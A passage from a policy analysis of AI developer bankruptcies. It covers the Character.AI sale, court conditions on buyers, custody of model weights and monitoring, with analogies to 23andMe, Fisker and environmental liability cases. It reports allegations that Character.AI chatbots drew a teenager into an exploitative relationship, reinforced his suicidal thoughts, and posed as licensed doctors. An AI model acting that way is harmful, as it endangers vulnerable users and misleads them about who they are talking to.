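| The seller's voluntary safety promises | Bind the buyer only if it adopts them or the order requires it |
| Harm from the buyer's own conduct, such as false statements about safety | The buyer is liable |
| Harm to a stranger, after the sale, from a copy stolen before it | The order probably doesn't protect the buyer, but the victim needs another legal ground to sue it |

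A buyer may also be liable for its own use of the model. Spencer Fane warns that a sale order may not protect a buyer who keeps using a model that the seller trained on copyrighted work without permission.

Congress can make an obligation follow an asset through a bankruptcy sale. Under section 363(o) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company that buys consumer loans from a bankrupt lender remains subject to the borrowers' claims and defences, as if it had bought the loans outside bankruptcy. A similar subsection could make anyone who buys model weights from a bankrupt developer responsible for guarding them.

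The form of the deal also affects whether the duties stay with the model. 23andMe moved its assets into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to TTAM. It could instead have used a Chapter 11 plan to make TTAM the owner of the original company. For an AI developer, the second method would leave any duties under California's SB 53 with the company that holds the model. But Walsh noted that a plan would take several months, and 23andMe estimated that waiting would cost $20 million or more. Creditors would therefore probably prefer the quicker sale.

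### The consumer privacy ombudsman

Congress has created a specialist reviewer, the consumer privacy ombudsman, for sales of personal information. If a company has told customers that it will not give their information to outsiders, section 363(b)(1) allows a sale only if it is consistent with the company's privacy policy, or if the court approves it after appointing an ombudsman and finding that nobody has shown it would break other laws. The ombudsman investigates and advises the court but cannot veto the sale.

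In the 23andMe bankruptcy, the parties agreed on Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, as privacy ombudsman. He and a colleague spent more than a month meeting the company, both leading bidders, creditors, regulators and lawyers for customers affected by a 2023 data breach, according to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025). In his 211-page report, he could not rule out that the sale would break the law. He mainly recommended that 23andMe get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. If the court would not require that, he suggested letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until customers consented. His weakest option was to notify customers directly and remind them that they could delete their data.

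Walsh thanked Richards for "marshaling the facts" but approved the sale without requiring consent. *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, called the report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts" and argued that Richards had treated a bankruptcy sale as riskier than an ordinary merger without showing why. Richards did have reason to worry about what customers understood, since many rarely logged in and the company had changed its privacy statement 22 times since 2007.

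TTAM still accepted substantial conditions. It has to follow 23andMe's privacy policies, always let customers delete their data, and tell them before using the data for a new purpose. Outside auditors must check its security every year, and state regulators can ask for a summary of each audit. The order exempts these conditions from its free-and-clear terms. It is hard to know how many of them came from Richards, because more than 30 states had objected to the sale and many were negotiating with the company. The Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory* credits Utah's advocacy for safeguards on deletion and research.

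The case is a useful model for conditions on a sale, but a weak precedent. The sale order disclaims any precedential value for its findings on customer data. The facts were also unusually favourable because the buyer was the company's co-founder, who planned to offer every employee a job and keep the same systems. The change of ownership would not move the data or expose it to anyone new. Walsh described the deal as a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025).

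No equivalent officer reviews the safety of an AI model. Selling a developer's chat logs might well require a privacy ombudsman, because they contain personal information. The ombudsman would ask whether users had agreed to the transfer, but would not have to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon or whether the buyer had anyone to monitor it. Customers of 23andMe could also delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million did so after the bankruptcy filing, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no similar way to avoid the risk.

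The parties to an AI bankruptcy could agree to appoint a safety reviewer without waiting for Congress. Walsh thought the law might not have required an ombudsman for 23andMe, but the parties appointed one anyway, and he used the ombudsman's report. A month is probably too short to test a powerful model thoroughly, but it is long enough to read the developer's evaluation record, interview the remaining engineers and inspect a bidder's security plan.

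### Fisker's recalls and servers

Fisker, a Californian maker of electric SUVs, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024 with several recalls unfinished. Its liquidation plan capped spending on recall parts at $750,000 and expected owners to pay for labour, Carscoops reported. The Justice Department objected that federal safety law makes the manufacturer pay for everything. After Fisker had changed its position on labour costs twice, the approved plan required the company to cover them, according to InsideEVs' *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules*.

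The repairs went ahead. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) shows that Fisker had fixed 2,893 of the 6,864 vehicles in a recall for loss of power by October 2024, and all of them a year later. Another recall, for a braking fault, reached all 7,745 vehicles by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623*, 2026). Owners of Fisker vehicles had a specific statute and a government department willing to go to court over it. An AI regulator that wanted the estate to pay for fixing a model would have no comparable statute to cite.

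American Lease agreed to buy Fisker's unsold SUVs for about $46 million. The cars relied on Fisker's cloud servers, and American Lease learned only after making the deal that their data might be impossible to move. InsideEVs reported that without the servers the cars would probably still drive but would lose their connection. American Lease objected to the liquidation plan. The objection put Fisker in a difficult position because money from the sale was paying for the bankruptcy, according to IndustryWeek's *What Happens When Your EV's Manufacturer Goes Bankrupt?*.

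Fisker and American Lease settled just before the court approved Fisker's chapter 11 plan. American Lease received a licence to some of Fisker's intellectual property, according to Davis Polk's *Fisker confirms and consummates chapter 11 plan*, and paid another $2.5 million to keep the servers running for five years. The payment added about 5% to the price of the cars.

Model weights are easy to copy, but the filters, user records and alerts that make the service safer may work only inside the seller's cloud accounts. If the buyer relaunches the model before rebuilding them, nobody will be monitoring it properly. The sale contract could require the seller to keep the old systems running, at the buyer's expense, until the new ones work. The buyer should test whether the safeguards work outside the seller's accounts before the auction, while it can still lower its bid or withdraw.

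### Who is allowed to buy the weights?

23andMe argued that bankruptcy law let it ignore state restrictions on selling personal data as long as its own privacy policy allowed the sale. Walsh disagreed, noting that general laws also restrict sales of firearms, endangered species and human organs, and that Congress had not indicated that a bankrupt seller could ignore them. By the same reasoning, a law limiting who could receive powerful model weights would normally bind a trustee.

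Section 363(l) of the Bankruptcy Code overrides laws that take away a company's property because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. A state law that made a developer forfeit its model weights when it filed for bankruptcy would therefore probably fail, but a law requiring every buyer of such weights to meet a security standard would have a better chance.

The federal government already restricts some foreign buyers. In April 2025 the Justice Department warned that 23andMe could not sell genomic data to firms at least 50% owned by companies based in China, Russia or certain other countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says 23andMe Deal Could Prompt National Security Review* (2025). 23andMe had said from the start that it would reject such bids. It also expected that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American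 businesses for security risks, might review the sale. The sale order required all parties to follow the foreign-investment rules where they applied. Tech Policy Press' *The 23andMe Collapse Exposes the Cracks in Genomic Data Governance* notes that nobody had tested these powers in a prominent case about genetic data.

A foreign company that bought a whole AI developer would probably face a CFIUS review. If it bought only the weights, it might argue that it had acquired a file rather than a business. Export controls could still cover that sale because they apply to the transfer of technology itself. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it would rescind the rule.

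The department has since shown that it can act without that rule. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If the government can do this to a solvent company, it can probably stop a bankrupt one from sending its weights abroad. It is less clear whether the government could use the same powers against an American buyer with poor security and no plans to export the model. Neither export controls nor CFIUS would require that buyer to hire staff to review the incident reports.

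### When a lender has a claim on the weights

A developer can pledge its weights as security for a loan, although Baker Donelson warns lenders that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral. Public examples of loans secured on weights alone are hard to find. Lenders may not need such loans, because a loan secured on everything a company owns would ordinarily cover its weights. 23andMe borrowed from JMB Capital Partners during its bankruptcy with roughly this kind of security, and the collateral included the assets sold to TTAM.

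If a developer defaults outside bankruptcy, the lender can try to seize the weights and sell them. The lender would also need the developer to delete its other copies or hand over control of its servers, since otherwise the developer could keep running the model. A bankruptcy filing stops the seizure, but section 363(k) usually lets the lender bid the amount it is owed instead of cash at the auction.

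If a lender buys the model by bidding the debt it is owed, the weights could end up with a company that has never run a model and probably isn't covered by SB 53. The estate would also get no new money for safety work. The lender would presumably look for another buyer, and would have to guard the weights until it found one. A court can restrict a lender's bid "for cause". A regulator could argue that having no plan to secure a dangerous model is sufficient cause, but this would be a new use of the rule.

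### How many conditions should a buyer accept?

Creditors usually want as few conditions on a sale as possible. Walsh found that 23andMe's assets would have sold for substantially less if the buyer had had to take on the company's liabilities. The main creditors were customers and former customers affected by the data breach, so a lower price would have hurt many of the people the privacy conditions protected. Creditors can also argue that a quick sale is good for safety because it keeps the service running and gives the engineers who know the model a reason to stay, while a long dispute over conditions may drive them away.

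Conditions on the sale would cost some creditors more than others. In the earlier invented example, $30 million of the sale price is left after the secured lender and the professionals are paid. Suppose the court requires the buyer to spend $6 million a year on safety for five years, and every bidder reduces its offer by the full $30 million. The lender and professionals still get everything they are owed, but the other creditors get nothing.

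Regulators can reply that bidders will not lower their offers to cover work that the law already requires or that they had planned to do anyway. 23andMe required every bidder to keep its privacy policies, and the price still rose almost sixfold from the opening bid. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because TTAM wanted to run the same business in the same way, and because keeping a deletion button costs much less than employing a security team for a model that may earn very little.

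Regulators also have more reason to insist on conditions when a model is sold than when most other assets are. Ram, Prince and colleagues warn in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (2025) that existing law does not fully protect people's genetic data in future sales, even though several states have laws specifically about such data. Buyers of model weights face fewer rules. The seller could find out how much safety conditions would lower the sale price by asking each bidder for two prices, one with the conditions and one without.

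## What happened when Character.AI went bankrupt?

Character.AI, a Californian company whose chatbots play characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and is selling its app, AI models and users' conversations. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia want the court to attach safety and privacy conditions to the sale. They failed to change the bidding rules in October, and Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hear objections to the sale on 7 and 8 December. The dispute has mostly been about children's safety and private data, with little reported discussion of guarding the models or keeping test records.

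### Google's licence and the first lawsuits

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google hired them back, along with some of their staff, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to the company's language-model technology. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts the fee at $2.7 billion. Much of the money reportedly went to investors, and Character.AI had lost many of the people who understood its models best.

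After the deal, Character.AI largely stopped training large models from scratch and began adapting open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to download. Securing the weights is therefore less urgent than at a frontier laboratory, because a thief would gain little that was not already public. The adaptations are more sensitive. In the opinion article *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) points out that the company acknowledges training its models on users' conversations, and cites a warning from European data protection authorities that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. A leak could expose users' secrets even if the model posed no wider danger.

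Google may also have received copies of the models Character.AI had in 2024 under its licence. The bankruptcy sale would not affect any such copies, because they are outside the estate.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026. According to Jones, it is still unclear whether Setzer's chats remain in the company's data or helped to train its models.

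Several states began investigating after Garcia sued. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It later announced closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention self-harm, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state also accused Character.AI of reusing old user data to fine-tune its model and of concealing how it used children's data, according to *kentucky attorney general files lawsuit against character ai*, a note by the law firm FKKS. Kentucky wants damages, which would be an ordinary claim in the bankruptcy, and an order requiring the company to change its practices,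 which bankruptcy probably would not cancel. But once Character.AI has sold its chatbot, an order against the old company alone will not help users.

Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Other states tried to negotiate, but they and the company "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). After about two years of investigating, these states had no agreement to enforce. This left them in a weaker position than the regulators of the airbag maker Takata, who had signed orders in place before Takata filed for bankruptcy.

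### The filing and Disney's licence

By October, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). AiSeek reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. The company had contacted 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use. Its banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

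The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the app would stay online during the case but would be wound down if nobody made a workable bid. About 12 million people were still using the platform in November, for an average of two hours a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Somebody therefore had to keep monitoring their conversations while the company looked for a buyer.

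On 13 October Character.AI asked the court to accept Disney as the opening bidder, at $20 million, for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims. Disney had by then paid $7.5 million. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* refers to a services agreement that the two companies made on 18 September.

*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Disney's licence covers the training and safety code but not user data or finished models. Disney would get the technology without taking over the app or responsibility for its users. Because the licence is non-exclusive, whoever buys the app should be able to use the same safety code.

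### The states' nine conditions

Forty attorneys general filed a notice on 14 October listing nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Several were about how the chatbot should operate. The buyer would have to check users' ages with more than a self-reported birthdate, restrict open-ended chats with minors, and provide safeguards for people in crisis. It would also have to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and end misleading claims about safety and whether characters are human.

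The states also wanted a privacy programme and a way for users to opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices. Every user was to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. The buyer could train models on chats only to the extent that users or their parents had validly agreed.

The conditions on age checks, minors and crises would have required the buyer to keep monitoring the deployed model. Character.AI had already restricted minors' chats, but the states warned that the restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. The restriction also depended on identifying minors correctly, and it did not cover a feature called Stories.

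California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, should bind the buyer even without a condition in the sale. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The nine conditions would have covered much more and applied in every state that signed the notice.

The coalition and the US Trustee both objected to the proposed bidding rules on 23 October. A week later Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). The final rules moved the auction from 23 November to 1 December and dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Disney kept its right to a $700,000 fee if another bidder beat it.

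23andMe had required every bidder to keep its privacy policies, but Character.AI did not use its standard contract to do this. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions. The contract offered the assets "as is" and did not treat state investigations as a serious problem with the business, so a new investigation would give the buyer little grounds to back out.

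The company had reason to keep the contract simple, because bidders were scarce and a long list of conditions might have left it with none and forced it to close the app. The attorneys general could reply that closing the app would at least stop it from harming children, and that a buyer unwilling to check users' ages should not run it. But they wanted users' data protected whether the app was sold or closed, and a company closing down would have had less money to protect it.

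### A new buyer and a privacy ombudsman

On 14 November Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the assets outside Disney's licence. The bid was $10 million in cash plus the assumption of some of Character.AI's liabilities. The sale contract named no parent company or investors, and the attorneys general objected to the secrecy. They could hardly judge whether the buyer had the money or staff to run a chatbot safely when they did not know who owned it. Faisal later reported that it belonged entirely to Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

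The states had more success in getting a consumer privacy ombudsman, although it was unclear whether Character.AI had made the kind of promise to users that requires one. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell users' information for money, but the US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny.

The court ordered the appointment anyway, and on 18 November the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), says her review covers "AI-related assets and platform operations" as well as accounts and chats. That scope is broad enough to include the models, but only as far as they affect consumers' privacy.

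Thomson has to report before any assets change hands. She had 13 days before the auction and 19 before the scheduled hearing. The 23andMe ombudsman worked for more than a month. Character.AI's data is probably harder to assess than 23andMe's, because a chat can reveal where a person lives, what their job is and what illnesses they have, even after someone removes the name.

### What the contract required

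The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed its contract on 16 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character.AI made new promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. It made these promises to Smirks and Pangs, and they lapse when the sale closes. Smirks and Pangs did not commit itself to any privacy or safety rules after the sale closes.

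The contract also requires the judge's order to transfer chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and to protect the buyer from liability for conversations users had before the sale. The order must not impose obligations that Smirks and Pangs has not accepted, so the buyer may be able to withdraw if Shannon adds the nine conditions.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) summarises the November objection by 42 attorneys general. They complained that the contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies, honour requests to delete data, or limit how it used the chats. The buyer could also pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling users or the court.

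State privacy laws, which vary, may still give some users the right to have their data deleted. Users could also delete their accounts before the sale, as the company reminded them in October. Account deletion helps only people who know about the bankruptcy and can still access their accounts. It also does not remove what a model has already learned from their chats.

Each user's chats come with profile details and an IP address, and Character.AI had given risk scores to users it flagged. The attorneys general treated these scores as sensitive personal data that could end up with an unknown buyer. But whoever monitors the app may need them, because deleting the score of someone who has talked about self-harm could leave the new reviewers unaware that this person needs attention. The court could let the buyer use the scores for safety but ban it from selling them or using them for advertising.

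The buyer had to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The final sale includes 58 server and AI infrastructure contracts, so Smirks and Pangs should have the computers to keep the app running. It may also choose to keep the safety reviewers, but the November contract did not require this.

The attorneys general also complained that bidders had seen information about the company's safety failures that the court, the states and users had not. This may be the closest the case has come to a dispute over an incident log. Regulators need that information to decide what conditions to ask for, just as buyers need it to decide what to pay. The company could have given the states the same documents under a confidentiality order.

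### Should the court leave out the models?

The states asked Shannon to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them. According to Jones, they wanted the models excluded too because deleting a child's chats does not prove that a model no longer contains traces of them, and because the company would still profit from data it may have had no right to use. Federal law generally prohibits companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

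The states relied on earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had made companies destroy models. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which had used customers' photos from its storage app to develop face recognition, to destroy models and algorithms built with biometric information from the app. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, had to destroy any models and algorithms built with personal information from children under 13.

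These orders support the idea that deleting the original data may not be enough. They are weaker authority for what the states want from Shannon, because both sets of companies agreed to their orders in settlements and no judge had to rule on a disputed demand to destroy a model. The companies were also still in business and could carry out the work. Character.AI has not agreed to destroy anything, and nobody has proved Kentucky's allegations about its data.

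The company may have the evidence to decide which models to exclude. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it kept records showing, "in material respects", where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Thomson or an outside engineer could use these records to find the models trained on minors' chats. It would be better to check them before closing, when the company's promises to the buyer lapse.

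Jones wants the court to pause the sale until somebody has reviewed Character.AI's models. If the company is still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, a one-month delay would cost about a third of the cash that the winning bidder has offered for the platform. The contract also requires the sale to close by 31 December. Reviewing only the models now running the app would be quicker than reviewing every model the company has trained.

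An excluded model's weights would stay with Character Technologies, the company in bankruptcy, which would soon have no business to pay for guarding them. The states would also need the court to order the weights deleted and have someone verify the deletion. Kentucky might object to immediate deletion because it could need the models as evidence. An independent custodian could keep a copy until Kentucky's case ended, but somebody would have to pay for this.

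Smirks and Pangs might also be left with an app and no usable model. Character.AI's switch to open-weight models makes this less of a problem, because the buyer could download a published model and adapt it again, using only chats from adults who had agreed to that use. The new version might be worse at playing popular characters for a while, but replacing the old model this way would probably cost far less than training a large one from scratch.

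### The auction and the companies' reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, more than double its opening offer. Character.AI valued the bid, including its non-cash parts, at over $32 million. Disney won its $20 million licence. Immersive Holdings is the backup buyer for the platform if the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through. Faisal puts Immersive's offer at $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration.

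Character.AI announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied that it was selling users' information "to a data buyer" and said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running. The data would move with the platform so users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company also said that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or their associated data, and that Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards".

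Leaving out minors' accounts is a substantial concession, since more than 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. But the states argue that Character.AI probably recorded many children as adults between 2022 and 2025, so some of their chats may still go to the buyer. It is also unclear what happens to the chats of someone who was 15 in 2023 and is an adult now. The sale also includes the AI models, and the announcement does not exclude those trained on minors' conversations.

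The minors' data that Smirks and Pangs does not buy will stay with Character Technologies. Deleting it quickly would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that Kentucky or injured families need. Keeping it would require secure storage and someone to control access after the app, and probably most of the staff, had gone. The sale order could set a date for deletion and reserve money for storage until then.

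The buyer's safety commitment is also hard to enforce as it stands. If Smirks and Pangs breaks it, a state might sue the company for misleading consumers, but only after the harm had occurred. The states also dispute that Character.AI's standards were high to begin with. Writing specific duties into the order would be more reliable because the court could enforce them directly.

The judge had not ruled as of 5 December. Immersive's backup offer gives him some room to insist on conditions. If Smirks and Pangs refused them and Immersive accepted, the creditors would lose $2.2 million in cash, plus or minus any difference in the non-cash parts of the bids. That is less than the cost of running the company for another month. But Immersive might also refuse them, and the company would then have to find another buyer or close the platform.

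### Which safety duties came up in court?

The table compares the four safety duties with accounts of the case in official releases and press reports. The docket has more than 200 entries, so a filing that received no coverage may have raised another issue.

| Duty | What participants raised | What no reported filing addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight custody | Whether to exclude models trained on unlawfully collected data | Who guards the weights, who finds leftover copies, and whether the buyer's security is adequate |
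| Incident log | Bidders' access to information about safety failures | Who keeps the log and answers regulators' questions after the sale |
| Evaluation record | Nothing directly; the training-data records cover where data came from, not how models performed in tests | Who keeps the test results and methods |
| Monitoring | Age checks, crisis safeguards and limits on minors' chats | How many reviewers must stay, and who pays them during the handover |

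Monitoring received the most attention because attorneys general had evidence that the chatbot was harming users, and consumer protection law gave them a reason to intervene. They had no similar reason to ask about test results. California's SB 53 probably never applied to Character.AI, since nothing suggests that it trained a model near the law's computing threshold. No official in the case was responsible for checking the models' security or evaluation records, and the company's creditors had little to gain by paying someone to do it.

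## Can former owners, parent companies, lenders or cloud hosts be made to take over?

When a polluter fails, US environmental law can make a former owner clean up and sometimes make a parent company pay for it. Lenders are mostly exempt. No US AI statute has a similar rule for a failed developer. A regulator who wanted a cloud host or an investor to guard the model's weights would have to rely on contracts, ordinary negligence law, or proof that someone had stripped the developer of its assets.

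### Former owners and Fieldwood's oil platforms

Companies that produce oil in US federal waters lease the seabed from the government and must plug the wells and remove the platforms when production ends. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's proposed rule, *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), explains that if one leaseholder cannot do this, the others are responsible for all of it. Former leaseholders are also responsible for the duties that accrued before they sold. The government wrote this joint liability into its regulations in 1997. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), a blog on offshore regulation, points out that it helps prevent companies from escaping the work by transferring their leases.

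Apache sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. Fieldwood promised to decommission the properties and to give Apache about $500 million in security, first as bank letters of credit and later partly as bonds from insurers. Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018 and again in August 2020, when it had nearly $2 billion of debt, according to Weil, its law firm. Its lenders took some of the assets by bidding about $1 billion of what it owed them. The old Apache properties went to a separate company, now called GOM Shelf, whose oil income was supposed to pay for removing the platforms. Shell, BP and other earlier owners objected that the plan did not deal properly with Fieldwood's environmental duties (Chutchian 2021, *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*).

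The plan took effect on 27 August 2021. Twelve days later GOM Shelf notified the government that it was defaulting on its decommissioning duties, according to a 2024 opinion by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas. Federal regulators ordered Apache and other current and former leaseholders to do the work. Apache began the work and drew on money set aside for it. The bond insurers then sued to avoid paying, but the court voided their lawsuit because the insurers had settled those arguments during the bankruptcy.

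Apache's parent, APA Corporation (2026), estimated in June 2026 that Apache might still have to spend $847 million on these properties, and it expected to recover only another $41 million from the security. Chevron, another former owner, lost $1.9 billion in the last quarter of 2023 on decommissioning Gulf assets it had sold (Offshore Technology, 2024), and it expected the work to take a decade (Fortune, 2024). The rule was expensive for former owners, but it did what regulators wanted by making companies with money and experience take the platforms down.

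The closest AI case would be a large developer that sells an old model to a smaller company, which then fails. Under a rule like the offshore one, the original developer would again have to guard the weights, because that duty began when it trained the model, but it would not have to monitor a chatbot that the buyer built later.

Apache could send a crew to a platform at a known location, but a developer that had sold its model would have no access to the buyer's servers and might not know how many copies the buyer had made. California's SB 53 doesn't give the developer a right to access anyone else's systems, so the sale contract would have to let the developer recover or delete the weights if the buyer failed. The buyer's other creditors might challenge that clause in bankruptcy.

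### When is a parent company liable?

A company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does, even if it owns all the shares. The Supreme Court applied this principle to pollution in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary in 1965 to buy a chemical plant in Michigan. The subsidiary continued to pollute the site, as the previous owner had. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt in 1977, leaving thousands of drums of waste, some of them leaking or exploding. The EPA planned a clean-up that would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the government sued CPC for part of it.

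Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous court, described two ways to make a parent company pay. A judge can disregard the subsidiary's separate existence if the parent misused it, most obviously to commit fraud. Otherwise, the government must show that the parent itself ran the polluting facility, which means managing its waste or deciding how it complied with environmental rules. Controlling the subsidiary is not enough, since parents routinely appoint a subsidiary's directors, monitor its performance and supervise its budget. When one person is an officer of both companies, courts presume that the person acts for the subsidiary while doing its business.

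The main evidence against CPC concerned G.R.D. Williams, its director of governmental and environmental affairs. Williams had no position at the subsidiary, but he issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. Souter thought this might be enough to make CPC liable and sent the case back to the lower courts.

If this test were applied to an AI developer, liability would depend on who ran the model. A parent that only approved the training budget would be an ordinary investor, but one whose own engineers held the encryption keys, or whose safety officer decided which incidents to report, would be in much the same position as CPC. However, no AI statute makes anyone who operates a model liable, as Superfund does for polluting facilities.

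Copying the *Bestfoods* test into AI law would also discourage parent companies from overseeing safety. CPC risked liability because Williams involved himself in environmental compliance, and a parent that had ignored the subject would have been safer. The OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can stop a model's release, would be more exposed to liability than a shareholder that never asked about safety. Legislators could avoid this by making any controlling parent responsible for its subsidiary's models, whether or not it got involved. That would be a large exception to limited liability, so they might limit the parent's responsibility to guarding the weights.

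### Moving the assets out before the company fails

Kerr-McGee spent decades treating wood, processing uranium and thorium, and making rocket-fuel chemicals. By the early 2000s it had closed most of these businesses, but it still had to clean up their sites. It moved its profitable oil and gas business into a new company, also called Kerr-McGee, and left the old liabilities with its chemical business, which it renamed Tronox and spun off in 2006. A few months later Anadarko bought the new Kerr-McGee for $18 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

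Under fraudulent-transfer law, a bankruptcy estate can recover property that a company transferred to hinder its creditors. It can also recover property that the company transferred for too little, if the company was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result. According to EPA's *Case Summary*, Judge Allan Gropper found in December 2013 that Kerr-McGee had made both kinds of transfer. The defendants argued that Tronox was solvent because lenders were willing to finance it, but he refused to rely on that market evidence. He put the damages between $5.15 billion and $14.17 billion.

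Anadarko settled for the lower figure, $5.15 billion. About $4.4 billion of that was for environmental clean-up and claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*. This included around $985 million for roughly 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation. Tronox's earlier settlement with regulators had provided only about $270 million, plus a share of whatever the lawsuit recovered.

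An AI developer could try something similar by moving its newest models and best customers to a sister company and leaving the old one with retired models, lawsuits and an incident log to maintain. Gropper's reasoning would help a trustee undo this, and investors' high valuation of the old company would not prove that it was solvent. But the trustee would have to show what the old company's liabilities were worth, which is harder here than in a pollution case, because engineers can estimate the cost of cleaning up a known site far more reliably than anyone can price the risk that someone will steal an old model.

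The remedy is also slow and usually provides money rather than people to do the work. Anadarko paid in January 2015, six years after Tronox filed for bankruptcy, and somebody would have to guard a model's weights during a delay like that.

The Bankruptcy Code normally lets a trustee challenge only transfers made in the two years before the filing, while most states' laws allow about four years. Kerr-McGee had transferred assets in stages since 2002, but Gropper treated the steps as one scheme. He noted that key documents signed in 2005 carried 2002 dates.

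### Why Congress protected lenders

Superfund makes the owner of a polluted site liable, and that owner could be a lender that took the property when a loan went bad. The statute therefore exempts anyone who holds ownership "primarily to protect his security interest" and does not participate in managing the facility. Lenders were unsure how much they could do before they counted as participating.

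Fleet Factors lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that later failed. After Fleet had the company's machinery auctioned, the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, and it spent nearly $400,000 removing them. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's finances gave it the "capacity to influence" environmental practices. The ruling added to the uncertainty for lenders that wanted to restructure a loan or foreclose, according to FindLaw's *Special Bulletin*. *Environmental Management and the Financial Community*, a guide for lawyers, says lenders were reluctant to give borrowers management advice and treated property that might be contaminated as worthless collateral.

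The EPA issued a rule protecting lenders in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later because the agency lacked the authority to make it. Congress put essentially the same protection into the statute in 1996 (McLane Middleton, *Federal Law Clarification of Lender Liability*), as part of an appropriations act (Buzbee 1996, *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*). A lender that did not help manage the site before foreclosure can now take it over without becoming liable as its owner, if it makes reasonable efforts to sell it.

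No statute would make a lender responsible for an AI developer's safety duties, so lenders do not yet need an exemption. If legislators create that liability, they should probably exempt lenders that never took control of the weights. Protection for a lender that does take the weights should not depend on trying to sell them quickly, because the quickest buyer may be the least careful. The law could instead require the lender to store the weights securely until it sells them to a suitable buyer.

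### Who else controls a failed developer's model?

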